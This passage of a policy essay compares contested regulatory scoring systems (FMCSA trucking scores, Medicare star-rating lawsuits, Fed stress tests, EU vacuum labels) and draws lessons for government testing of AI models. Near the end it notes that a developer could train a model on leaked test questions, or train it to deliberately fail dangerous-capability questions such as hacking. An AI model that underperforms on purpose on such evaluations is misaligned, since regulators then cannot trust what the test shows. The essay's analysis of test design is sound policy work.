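The industry did better in Congress, which passed the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act in December 2015. The Act removed freight companies' percentiles and alerts from the public website. The companies can still log in to see their own, inspectors still use them, and bus companies' results are still public. The Act also left the underlying inspection and crash records public, and FMCSA publishes its formulas, so an outsider can probably estimate a hidden score roughly.

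The Act also ordered a study of the method. The National Academies' *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) described the system as "conceptually sound" but said several features needed work. The main recommendation was to develop, within two years, a model based on item response theory, a technique used to score exams. An exam model estimates a candidate's ability from answers to questions of differing difficulty. In the trucking version, violations replace questions and the model estimates each company's "safety culture". The data would largely determine how much each violation counts, whereas the present weights rest partly on the judgment of enforcement experts. According to FMCSA's slides on the study, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*, the panel considered the existing system "defensible" but lacking a principled scientific basis.

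FMCSA planned to run a full model by April 2019 and evaluate it that June. In February 2023 it rejected the recommended model and proposed other changes (FCCR, *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers*). In November 2024 it decided to go ahead with seven changes (FMCSA, 2024). One replaces the 1-to-10 severity scale with weights of 1 and 2. Another ends the fixed comparison groups, so a company's percentile should no longer jump when one more inspection moves it into a new group. None sets a higher minimum number of inspections like the one the GAO tested, so the smallest companies would still have unstable rates.

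FMCSA said it would announce a launch date later, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA to move ahead with revamped CSA scores*. The method FMCSA published in June 2026 still used the old scale and groups. Nine years after the study, the agency had not adopted the recommended model or put its own alternative into force.

### Correcting the record

A company that disputes an entry can file a request through DataQs, FMCSA's online correction system. The request usually goes to the state agency that recorded the entry, so the agency reviews its own inspectors' work.

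If a judge dismisses a driver's ticket, the company can send in the certified papers and FMCSA will remove the violation. If the court convicts the driver on a different charge, the violation's severity falls to 1. A violation also counts when the officer gives only a warning, but then there is no court case that could clear it. Crashes count regardless of fault unless the company persuades FMCSA that an eligible crash was not preventable.

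The department's Inspector General concluded in 2014 that the correction process still needed improvement, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. FMCSA was still working on the process in 2026. PolicyRisk's *FMCSA Revises DataQs Rules for Motor Carrier Grants* (2026) describes an April notice that makes new DataQs rules a condition of federal safety grants to the states, which must submit plans for carrying out the rules.

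DataQs corrects factual errors in a company's record but does not change the scoring method, so it would not resolve the main complaints even if it worked perfectly. Some states cite certain violations more often than others do, so a company that works mainly in a strict state can have an accurate record and a misleading percentile. A company also cannot use DataQs to argue that three inspections are too few to base a percentile on.

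### Brokers and the duty to check

Private parties' use of federal safety findings became more important in May 2026. Shawn Montgomery had lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped beside an Illinois road. The other driver worked for Caribe Transport II, and C.H. Robinson, a large broker, had arranged the load. Montgomery sued the broker for negligent hiring. He said that Caribe had a "conditional" rating from FMCSA, which had found problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. A company with that rating may still operate.

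The lower courts rejected the claim because a 1994 statute bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking. The Supreme Court unanimously revived it in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). The statute lets states keep their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that choosing a trucking company concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless.

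Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote separately that brokers who act reasonably and hire reputable companies should be able to defend themselves. He conceded that brokers are often badly placed to compare companies' safety, and that lawsuits can be expensive even for brokers who win. C.H. Robinson has pointed out that the decision does not define "reasonable care".

The case concerned an official rating, not a percentile, but it will probably also affect how brokers use the data behind the percentiles. Wiseman (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Montgomery Decision Means for Carriers*, tells trucking companies that the ruling bears directly on their ratings and on their inspection and crash records. A broker that does not know how much care a jury will expect has good reason to check everything it can find, including figures based on too little data to mean much. The coalition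 of 2012 complained that FMCSA was making brokers judge fitness. State negligence law may now make them do it, and a trucking company that loses work as a result will find it hard to blame FMCSA in court, because that law, not the agency, is putting pressure on the broker.

Brokers want Congress to settle what they must check. FTR's *Reaction to the Supreme Court decision* describes a pending House bill that would create a federal standard for selecting trucking companies. In 2025 the House passed a provision that would have required FMCSA to list online whether each company met its operating requirements. A broker that chose a company with a positive listing would have counted as prudent. The final law omitted the provision. If it had been included, the listing would have protected brokers from liability, and a company without a positive listing could have argued, as the plaintiffs did in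 the dioxin case, that an official finding had legal consequences for the people who act on it.

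## Star ratings for Medicare health plans

By statute, the government pays an insurer less when its Medicare health plan gets a bad star rating. The loss doesn't depend on customers acting on the rating, as it does for a trucking company with a bad percentile, so insurers have had little trouble getting courts to hear their complaints. They have won several cases.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Members can let the government pay their doctors directly or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. Each October the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, rates the private plans from one to five stars for the following year. The ratings were originally meant to help people choose a plan, but since 2012 they have also affected how much the government pays the plans.

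### From raw scores to payments

CMS used 42 measures for the 2024 ratings, as Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra* (2024). One counts complaints per 1,000 members, and another tracks whether members with diabetes keep taking their medication. By 2026 there were 45 measures.

CMS converts raw scores into stars by grading on a curve. For most measures, a clustering algorithm sorts that year's scores into five groups, making the scores within each group as similar as possible. The boundaries between the groups are called *cut points*. To make them less sensitive to a few odd scores, CMS splits the scores at random into ten batches, runs the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different batch each time, and averages the results. For the diabetes measure in 2024, the cut points were 80%, 85%, 87% and 91%, so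 a plan with 86% got three stars and a plan with 87% got four. CMS uses a separate method for measures that come from member surveys.

Finally, CMS takes a weighted average of the stars and rounds it to the nearest half star. An average of 3.74 becomes 3.5 stars, and 3.76 becomes 4.

That rounding matters because star ratings affect how much CMS pays insurers. CMS sets a benchmark for each area, which is the most it will pay to cover an average member, and each insurer bids. An insurer that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus a share of the difference, called a rebate, which it can use for extra benefits or lower premiums. A rating of four stars or more raises the benchmark. The insurer's share of the difference is 50% for ratings below 3.5 stars, 65% for 3.5 or 4 stars, and 70% for 4.5 or 5 stars. CMS can terminate a plan that stays below three stars for three years in a row.

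Suppose an insurer bids $900 a month per member against a benchmark of $1,000. With 3.5 stars, it receives 65% of the $100 difference, or $65, as a rebate. If a 4-star rating raises the benchmark to $1,050, the rebate becomes 65% of $150, or $97.50. For an insurer with 100,000 members, that half star is worth $39 million a year. Healthcare Dive reported that low ratings were set to cost Humana, one of the largest Medicare insurers, $1 billion or more in revenue in 2026.

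### The cap and the outliers

Insurers wanted predictable cut points, and CMS made two changes to steady them. In 2019 it adopted one of them, a cap it calls a guardrail, which first applied to the 2023 ratings. On measures scored from 0 to 100, a cut point may not rise or fall by more than 5 points from one year to the next. CMS accepted that a capped cut point would sometimes lag behind real changes in quality.

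In 2020 CMS decided to remove extreme outliers before clustering, starting with the 2024 ratings. It removes a score only if its distance from the middle half of the scores is more than three times the width of that half. Most such outliers are very low scores that pull the cut points down, so removing them makes stars harder to earn. CMS expected the change to save Medicare $808.9 million for 2024, and more in later years.

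The cap would have delayed much of this effect, because the 2024 cut points could rise only 5 points above the old, lower ones. CMS avoided the delay by removing the outliers from the 2023 scores, recomputing the 2023 cut points, and measuring the cap from those.

In a hypothetical example, a plan needed 80 points last year to earn four stars on one measure. The cut point would have been 84 without the outliers. This year, clustering sets the cut point at 88, and a plan scores 86.

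| | Cap measured from the actual cut point | Cap measured from the recomputed cut point |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's cut point | 80 | 84 |
| Highest cut point the cap allows this year | 85 | 89 |
| This year's final cut point | 85 | 88 |
| Result for a plan scoring 86 | four stars | three stars |

A difference of one star on one measure can change a plan's overall rating. If the plan has 40 equally weighted measures, an extra star on one of them adds 0.025 to its average. That would raise an average of 3.74 to 3.765, which rounds to four stars and qualifies the plan for the bonus.

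### "The prior year's cut point"

SCAN Health Plan, a California nonprofit, had held 4.5 stars since 2018 but fell to 3.5 for 2024. Had CMS measured the cap from the actual cut points, SCAN would have received four stars and qualified for about $250 million in extra funding. It sued in December 2023, and on 3 June 2024 Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its favour in *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024). Four days later, Judge Moss reached the same conclusion in a suit by Elevance, another large insurer. Elevance put its lost bonuses at $500 million, according to Healthcare Dive.

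The regulation barred cut points from moving by more than the cap "from 1 year to the next", and its definitions compared each cut point with "the prior year's". Both judges thought this could only mean the cut points that CMS had actually used. Moss compared the cap to a rent-control law, under which a tenant would expect a limit on yearly increases to start from the rent she paid last year, even if the landlord had since found a better way to calculate rents.

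CMS replied that it was comparing like with like and that it had announced its plan in advance. It had indeed described the recomputation in two preambles, the explanatory texts that accompany a rule, once when it proposed the outlier change and again when it adopted it. But it never put the recomputation into the regulation itself, and a preamble cannot override the regulation it introduces. In the dioxin case, judges had deferred to a department's reading of its own criteria. Nichols refused to defer here because he found only one reasonable reading. (CMS's drafting had slipped before. In May 2022 it accidentally deleted the outlier rule from the regulations, and it did not restore the rule until the following April.)

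CMS probably had the better statistical argument, since the actual 2023 cut points included distortions that it was trying to remove. Moss agreed that accuracy was important, but pointed out that CMS had knowingly given up some accuracy for predictability when it adopted the cap, and that it could propose a new rule if it regretted that choice. SCAN did not dispute that CMS had the power to write a one-year exception into the regulation. An agency has to follow its published method until it changes it, even if a departure would produce a fairer score.

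The insurers also avoided the procedural problems that defeated other challengers. In SCAN's case, CMS did not dispute that the rating was final agency action. It argued that SCAN should have objected during the rule's comment period, but Nichols held that a company can raise such an objection when the agency applies the rule to it. The trucking coalition lost because it sued over a scoring system more than a year after the deadline, but an insurer gets a new rating to challenge every October.

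Elevance's victory was narrower than SCAN's. Elevance and several affiliates had sued over nine contracts, but its expert showed that measuring the cap from the actual cut points would change only one rating, raising a Georgia plan from 3 stars to 3.5. Moss granted relief only for that plan.

Because CMS grades plans on a curve, correcting one or two ratings can make the others misleading. Moss noticed this and left CMS to decide whether to recalculate other insurers' ratings too. CMS then recalculated the 2024 ratings of all plans. Coral Health Advisors' *Health Care Matters* (2024) reported that each plan kept whichever score was higher and that insurers could submit new bids by 28 June. This spared CMS a series of identical lawsuits, and no insurer was worse off because of SCAN's victory. But the final ratings mixed scores from two methods, and the government paid the extra cost of the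 higher scores.

### A silent telephone call

CMS also has test callers ring insurers' call centres to check whether members can get help in foreign languages. According to RISE's *Judge orders CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's 2025 Star ratings*, one such caller was connected to a French-speaking representative at UnitedHealthcare's centre. The recording picked up breathing, but the caller never asked the question that opens the test. After eight minutes the representative hung up, and CMS recorded the call as a failure. That failure lowered some of UnitedHealthcare's plans from 5 stars to 4. One call can matter this much presumably because most plans pass nearly all their test calls, so the cut points are very close together.

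UnitedHealthcare sued in Texas on 30 September 2024 and won on 22 November. Judge Jeremy Kernodle found that CMS had broken its own guidelines for scoring the calls, which made the result arbitrary and capricious. He ordered CMS to strike the call and immediately recalculate and republish the ratings, as Becker's reported in *UnitedHealthcare beats CMS in Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuit*. The government filed an appeal in January 2025 and withdrew it three days later, according to the docket that Georgetown Law keeps.

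Kernodle also held that CMS had unlawfully let a private contractor decide whether the call had failed, Healthcare Dive reported. This holding could matter to a government that pays outside laboratories to test AI models. The laboratory can probably run the test, but the agency would be safer if its own officials reviewed the disputed items and decided the result. The agency should also keep complete logs, since the recording of the call was UnitedHealthcare's best evidence.

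### Suits that failed

Ratings fell across the industry for 2025, and several insurers sued. The number of five-star plans dropped from 38 to seven. Humana had more at stake than most insurers because the share of its members in plans with at least four stars fell from 94% to 25%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Humana to appeal loss in MA star ratings lawsuit*.

Humana sued in October 2024, while its appeal within CMS was still pending. CMS rejected that appeal the following April, but Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the lawsuit in July 2025 because Humana had filed it too early. Healthcare Dive noted that Humana had asked for a decision by December 2024 so that it could use the result in its bids for 2026. SCAN did not face this obstacle, because CMS's internal appeals do not cover the rating method or the cut points. Whether an insurer must appeal internally first therefore seems to depend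 on what it is disputing, and an insurer that misjudges this can lose a year.

Within days, Humana filed a new suit over three test calls that CMS had counted as failures. O'Connor upheld the ratings in October 2025, and Law360's *Humana Inc. et al v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) summarised him as saying that CMS had the right to give a poor rating. UnitedHealthcare had pointed to a step in the guidelines that the test caller skipped, but Humana did not persuade the judge that CMS had broken a rule. Humana appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the case was still pending in June 2026.

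Elevance lost a second case in 2025, over the 2025 ratings. Some of its plans had narrowly missed the next half star, and it objected to how CMS rounded scores at the sixth decimal place. The judge called the company's reasoning "perplexing", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Elevance Health loses Medicare Advantage star ratings suit to CMS*. Elevance also argued that CMS had no authority to adjust survey scores for differences between plans' members. The judge found enough authority in regulations that mentioned the adjustment as something CMS already made, though they did not expressly allow it.

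Courts have been stricter about whether CMS followed its rules than about whether those rules measure quality well. Adjusting survey results for differences between members is reasonable, and judges have little reason to redesign the adjustment. The insurers that won in 2024 did not ask a judge to decide whether clustering was a good method.

### Why the rules attracted lawsuits and shortened them

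CMS originally ran the ratings under its general power to give members information, without publishing its method as a regulation. In 2017 it proposed to codify the calculation, saying this would make the system more transparent and help insurers plan several years ahead. It knew that changes would then take longer.

Codifying the method also made it easier to sue. An insurer can recompute its rating from the published formula using a different reading of one sentence, then calculate how much money the difference is worth. That calculation gives the insurer a reason to sue and much of the evidence it needs for standing. Elevance's expert did this, and Moss checked the arithmetic himself. Banks could not do the same with their stress tests while the Federal Reserve kept its models secret.

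The precise rules also made the cases quick. The judges had to compare what the regulation or the guidelines required with what CMS had done, and neither side needed to call witnesses on how to measure good health care. SCAN won in about six months and UnitedHealthcare in under eight weeks. The bidding calendar also sped up the cases, because a ruling is worth much less to an insurer after it has bid.

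An agency testing AI models could expect similar lawsuits if its scores affected payments or eligibility. If its published protocol gave every model three attempts at a task, a company whose model got only two would have a strong case, even if the task was well designed. The agency might prefer to publish less, but companies would then have less chance to prepare, and a court would have less evidence that the agency had acted consistently.

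### Clover's attack on the measures

Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars a Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings* points out that, until 2026, courts had considered only challenges to how CMS applied its measures. Clover Health, a smaller insurer with about 150,000 members, challenged the measures themselves. It had received 3.5 stars for 2026 and said about $120 million was at stake. Clover had complained to CMS several times before the ratings came out. CMS first replied that it could not change measures during the year, and later that the complaint was outside the scope of the preview in which insurers check their scores.

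In May 2026 Judge Lisa Godbey Wood, in Georgia, held that CMS had unlawfully used 20 measures to rate Clover. Crowell & Moring's *Clover Insurance v. HHS* explains that she read the statute as limiting the ratings to data from three named collection systems, two of them member surveys, and ten of the measures used data from other sources. The other ten were unlawful because CMS had set their specifications in technical notes that it issues each year without notice and comment. The Medicare Act requires notice and comment for a "substantive legal standard" that governs payment. CMS argued that the specifications were not such a standard, but Wood disagreed because the rating, in her words, is "a deciding principle in the payment amount".

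This is a much bigger problem for CMS than the 2024 rulings. CMS could have fixed the SCAN problem by adding a sentence to a regulation. It can put the technical notes through notice and comment, although that would slow down every revision. To change the limit on data, it may need Congress. CMS had already begun to simplify the system. In April it removed almost a dozen measures and restored an older, more generous bonus system, changes that will increase payments to insurers by over $18 billion in the next decade, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*.

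The courts disagree about the technical notes. Humana's lawyer told the Fifth Circuit in *Rule 28(j) supplemental authority in Humana v. HHS* (Kimberly, 2026) that Wood's ruling "conflicts squarely" with O'Connor's. Wood's reasoning does not carry over directly to other agencies, because the Medicare Act requires notice and comment for some guidance that the Administrative Procedure Act would exempt. Still, it suggests a risk for AI testing, where benchmarks go out of date so quickly that an agency will want to revise them in technical documents. If a statute ties money to the score, a court may treat each revision as a change in the law.

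CMS recalculated Clover's rating at 4.5 stars, half a star more than Clover had asked for. It also recalculated the other plans' 2026 ratings using a different method, again keeping only the increases, and the average rating hardly changed. Clover's method would not have helped every plan, since dropping measures that a plan does well on lowers its score. The research firm Capstone projected that UnitedHealthcare's largest contract, for example, would fall from 4.5 stars to 4, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Unpacking CMS' decision to recalculate 2026 MA star ratings*.

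Elevance sued in July, saying the difference in methods had cost it $115 million. SCAN and Alignment Healthcare sued the following week, after CMS refused to use Clover's method for the whole industry (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *'The system is undeniably broken'*). CMS appealed Wood's ruling later that month.

The 2027 ratings came out in October, and by the end of the month at least five insurers had sued over them with nearly identical arguments. One was CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna and was trying to avoid a $2 billion loss, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CVS sues to prevent $2B Medicare Advantage star ratings hit*. CMS's practice of sharing gains and cancelling losses gives insurers good reason to keep suing. An insurer that sues risks little beyond its legal fees, and one that doesn't may still get a higher rating if a competitor wins.

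## Stress tests of large American banks

CMS had published its formula, so Medicare insurers could recompute their results and sue over a single sentence. Large American banks could not recompute their stress test results, which determined how much capital they had to hold, because the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, did not fully publish the models it used. In December 2024 the Fed promised to open the models to public comment, and the banks' trade groups sued the next day. Two years later they had most of what they wanted without a court ruling.

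### From emergency exercise to capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In early 2009 investors did not know which banks had enough capital. The Fed and other regulators estimated how the 19 largest would fare if the recession deepened, and in May they published the results for each bank, although bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential. Ten of the 19 needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital.

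The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the test annual and required the Fed to publish a summary of the results. The Fed also began using the results to decide whether a bank could safely make its planned dividends and share buybacks, which it could block. But a bad result did not change the bank's standing capital requirement, which included the same 2.5% buffer for every large bank.

In March 2020 the Fed adopted a rule under which each bank's stress test result sets its *stress capital buffer*, which replaces the fixed 2.5% buffer (Federal Reserve, 2020). From then on, a change in the Fed's models could raise a bank's legal capital requirement even if nothing at the bank had changed.

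### How the Fed calculates the buffer

Each year's test starts with a scenario, a hypothetical recession in which, for example, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall sharply. The Fed's models then combine the scenario with each bank's own data to project its revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters. The Fed measures capital as a ratio, dividing the bank's common equity by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. It takes the lowest ratio in the projection and applies this formula:

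stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher

The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its common shares over four quarters, measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank must hold the buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the very largest banks must also meet a surcharge.

Suppose Bank A has $800 billion of risk-weighted assets and starts with a ratio of 12.5%. The models project a low of 9.3%, and the bank plans to pay $4 billion in dividends, which is 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.2% plus 0.5%, or 3.7%. The Fed then revises its model of credit-card losses, which reduces the projected low by half a point. Bank B is the same size but looks safer in the test, and the revision reduces its projected low by half a point too.

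| | Bank A | Bank A after the revision | Bank B | Bank B after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Lowest projected ratio | 9.3% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Planned dividends | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fall plus dividends | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The revision raises Bank A's capital requirement by half a percent of $800 billion, or $4 billion. Bank B's requirement stays the same because the 2.5% floor applies either way. Banks well above the floor therefore have much more reason to dispute the models than banks near it.

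A bank that falls short faces limits on shareholder payouts and bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The article also reported that the projected fall in the banks' capital was 1.8% in the 2025 test, down from 2.8% the year before. Individual banks saw bigger swings. The tests gave Goldman Sachs a buffer of 5.5% in 2023, 6.2% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025. A bank that expects such swings will probably hold extra capital in case the next result is bad, and it cannot lend against that capital or pay it out.

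### Asking the Fed to reconsider

A bank that disagrees with its preliminary buffer has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider. In 2020 the Fed turned down all five banks that asked, including Goldman Sachs. When Goldman asked again in 2024, the Fed agreed to treat some of the bank's past expenses differently and cut its buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%, which was worth about $1.4 billion in capital. In 2025 Morgan Stanley obtained a larger cut, from 5.1% to 4.3%, or roughly $4 billion.

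On reconsideration, the Fed cut Morgan Stanley's buffer by about a sixth, which suggests that its first figure can be substantially wrong. Reconsideration suits a bank that can point to something unusual in its own accounts. It was much less useful for challenging the Fed's models, because a bank that could not see the equations could hardly show that one of them was wrong. The Fed was also reviewing its own work, as state agencies do when a trucking company disputes an inspection.

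### The lawsuit

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would soon seek public comment on major changes to the tests. Its press release, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), gave changes in administrative law as the reason. The Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference six months earlier.

The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the Fed in federal court in Ohio with the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reported that they wanted the Fed to open the tests' design to public comment. They did not ask the court to abolish the tests. In their complaint, they described the models as "adopted in secret", according to Banking Dive.

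The groups argued that the models and scenarios were legislative rules and that the Fed had adopted them without notice and comment. The Fed had followed that procedure for the 2020 rule itself, but that rule based the buffer on the test, so a bank's requirement depended on equations and scenarios that the public had never seen in draft. A revised equation looked like a rule because it applied to every bank in the test.

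The Fed could reasonably have argued that it was applying an existing rule to individual banks, which does not normally require notice and comment. It had also taken comments on its general approach, beginning in December 2017, before adopting a policy statement on how it develops, uses and validates the models (Federal Reserve, 2019). A court might have found that taking comments on general principles was enough, or that the equations were too important to leave out of the comment process.

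The banks' position looks stronger after Clover's victory over CMS in May 2026, because the judge treated technical specifications as binding standards when they affected payment. But she relied on a special provision of the Medicare Act, and the banks had no equivalent provision. They would have had little trouble showing final agency action, since a bank that ignored its capital buffer faced automatic limits on its payouts.

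The plaintiffs had reason to sue even though the Fed had just promised to change the practice. Its promise to propose new rules was not binding, and a later Board could have dropped it. The usual six-year deadline for challenging the Fed's 2019 policies was also due to run out in February 2025. The threat of the suit had already had an effect. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

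The groups asked the court to rule without a trial, by 31 October, so that any changes would apply to the next test (American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit*). In May 2025 they joined the Fed in asking for a pause, saying that the Fed had made progress and that both sides' resources would be better spent on the rulemaking. The judge agreed, and the court extended the pause on 31 July, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Court grants extension of pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

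### What the Fed changed

The first proposal, in April 2025, aimed to reduce volatility. The Fed would average each bank's results over two years and give banks until January, rather than October, to meet a new requirement. The Federal Reserve (2025) said these changes were not designed to materially alter overall capital requirements.

With averaging, a bank's requirement changes each year by half the difference between its latest result and its result from two years earlier. If results move up and down at random, this halves the typical yearly change. When a bank becomes riskier, its requirement also rises by only half as much in the first year.

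To address secrecy, the Fed published its models and the scenarios for the 2026 test for comment in October 2025. It also proposed to take comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

In February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios "substantially similar" to its drafts, so the comments had apparently changed little. It also froze the banks' buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took public feedback into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, dissented from the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, he said he had opposed notice and comment for the models because it would make the tests stagnate, and that they were already stagnating (Barr, 2026).

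Because of the freeze, one year's test had no effect on capital, but the freeze probably did not lower the banks' requirements overall. In the June 2026 results, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Newly calculated buffers would therefore probably have been lower for many banks. A freeze before a bad year would be more dangerous.

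The Fed announced the final rules on 30 September 2026, after a 6–1 vote with Barr against. They largely follow the proposals, as 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will take comments every year on the scenarios and material model changes, and it expects the new rules to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has commented on. The Fed also asked for comments on a new model of banks' fee and other non-interest income.

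By early December the trade groups had decided to withdraw their suit, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026). The groups cited the averaging and the Fed's disclosure of its equations, variables and coefficients before the test. The banks obtained the procedure they had sued for, but other companies gained no precedent on whether a secret model counts as a legislative rule.

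### Secrecy and gaming

The main argument for secrecy is that banks that know the test can improve their results without reducing their risk. Suppose a published model assumes losses of 6% on one kind of property loan and 3% on another, though the two are equally risky. A bank can switch from the first to the second and lower its buffer. If every large bank does this, they will all hold the same kind of loan, and they will all lose money at once if those loans go bad.

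When the Federal Reserve expanded what it published about the stress test in 2019, it noted that some earlier commenters had warned that banks could use detailed disclosures to reverse-engineer the test. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and stop developing their own. A weakness in the Fed's model would then become a weakness in the whole industry's risk management.

Knowing the year's scenario helps a bank even more than knowing the models. If the scenario combines collapsing house prices with steady oil prices, a bank could temporarily buy assets that do well in that kind of recession. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that disclosure would turn the test into an "ossified exercise" and that gaming and less conservative models would weaken capital requirements. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for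 stricter financial regulation, made a similar case in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025).

The banks reply that they cannot correct or plan for a test they cannot see. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams used a theoretical model to show that banks game the test if it is revealed, but hiding it can make them avoid socially valuable loans for fear of failing. In their model, some disclosure can be the best policy even when banks can game the test.

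There is little direct evidence on how much banks would game the Fed's test, largely because they saw the full models only in October 2025. Even before then, the results were partly predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015) that a bank's projected losses in one year's test were a good guide to its projected losses in the next.

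The most troubling precedent comes from housing finance. A federal regulator set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, using a stress test published in full as a regulation. The companies kept passing it until shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen blamed a scenario that was too mild and a model that the regulator had not updated with new data. This supports Barr's point about stagnation more than the one about gaming. The Fed's new procedure carries the same risk if every model improvement must wait for public comment, although the Fed can still make immaterial changes without it.

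### Designs between full secrecy and full disclosure

In 2019 the Fed tried a compromise, publishing fuller descriptions of its models and the loss rates they produced for groups of similar loans and for portfolios of hypothetical loans. The Federal Reserve (2019) said it aimed to improve public understanding while keeping its ability to test banks independently. A bank could use these figures to check roughly whether its own estimates were in line with the Fed's, but it could not recompute its buffer.

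Another option is to publish the models in full and keep the year's scenario secret until it is too late for banks to react. A bank could then challenge a bad equation and estimate its buffer under a range of recessions, but could not prepare for a specific one. This would not have fully answered the banks' legal argument, which covered both the models and the scenarios because both affect the requirement.

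The Fed now publishes a draft of the scenario, so it has to limit banks' gaming of the test in other ways. Its 2025 proposal moved the date of the balance sheets it tests from the end of December to the end of September, which gives banks less chance to rearrange their assets after seeing the draft. Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses also face two hypothetical market shocks, and only the larger loss counts. A bank that protects itself against one shock may still do badly in the other.

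Barr would separate the test from the capital requirement, Banking Dive reported. The Fed could then change the test freely and use it to look for weaknesses, while higher fixed capital minimums kept banks safe. Banks would lose much of their legal argument, because the models would no longer determine their capital requirements. The test results would also be harder to challenge in court, even if investors still punished a bank for a poor one.

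### How far the argument applies to AI test questions

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI test questions than for bank scenarios. A bank has to buy or sell assets to game its test, which costs money and sometimes reduces its risk. An AI developer that has the questions can train a model on the answers, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model handles new problems. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the developer may want a low score and could train the model to fail those particular questions.

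The case for hiding the method is weaker, because a developer gains much less from knowing how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how the agency scores the answers and where the pass mark lies. An agency could take comments on all of these and keep the live questions secret. It could also publish sample questions, as the Fed did with its invented loans, and release old questions once it has replaced them, so that developers could look for errors in the scoring. The American government would have to declassify old questions from its classified AI benchmarks before releasing them.

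If an AI model's test score became binding, its developer could argue, as the banks did, that the test questions were rules. A court would probably be reluctant to require public comment on every question, since disclosing the questions in advance would undermine the test. It might be less lenient with an agency that also kept the passing score secret.

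## European product tests: vacuum cleaner labels and car emissions

The American banks and insurers mostly disputed how an agency had adopted or applied its method. Dyson, the British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that an EU test measured the wrong thing. A court struck the test down in 2018. Dyson then spent five years seeking compensation but received none.

### The empty container

The EU energy label grades household appliances from A to G. A 2010 directive brought vacuum cleaners into the scheme and left the details for each type of product to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The labels had to show how much energy a product consumes "during use". That phrase appears 15 times in the directive, according to *Dyson and Others v Commission* (Ćapeta, 2023), an adviser's opinion to the EU's highest court. In May 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation under which vacuum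 cleaners were tested with an empty dust container. From September 2014, manufacturers had to supply labels based on that test.

The choice to test vacuum cleaners empty mattered to Dyson because dust clogs the bag and filter of a conventional machine, which then loses suction and uses more power. Dyson's "cyclonic" machines spin the dust out of the air and work as well when full as when empty. The test therefore measured Dyson's products fairly but made its competitors' products look better than they were in normal use. Dyson had sent the Commission a comparison of 80 vacuum cleaners in September 2012, while the regulation was still in preparation.

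Dyson also tried to make the test conditions public. In Belgium, it sued the seller of Bosch and Siemens vacuum cleaners for not telling buyers that the grades on their labels came from tests with an empty bag. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that nobody could add such information to the label.

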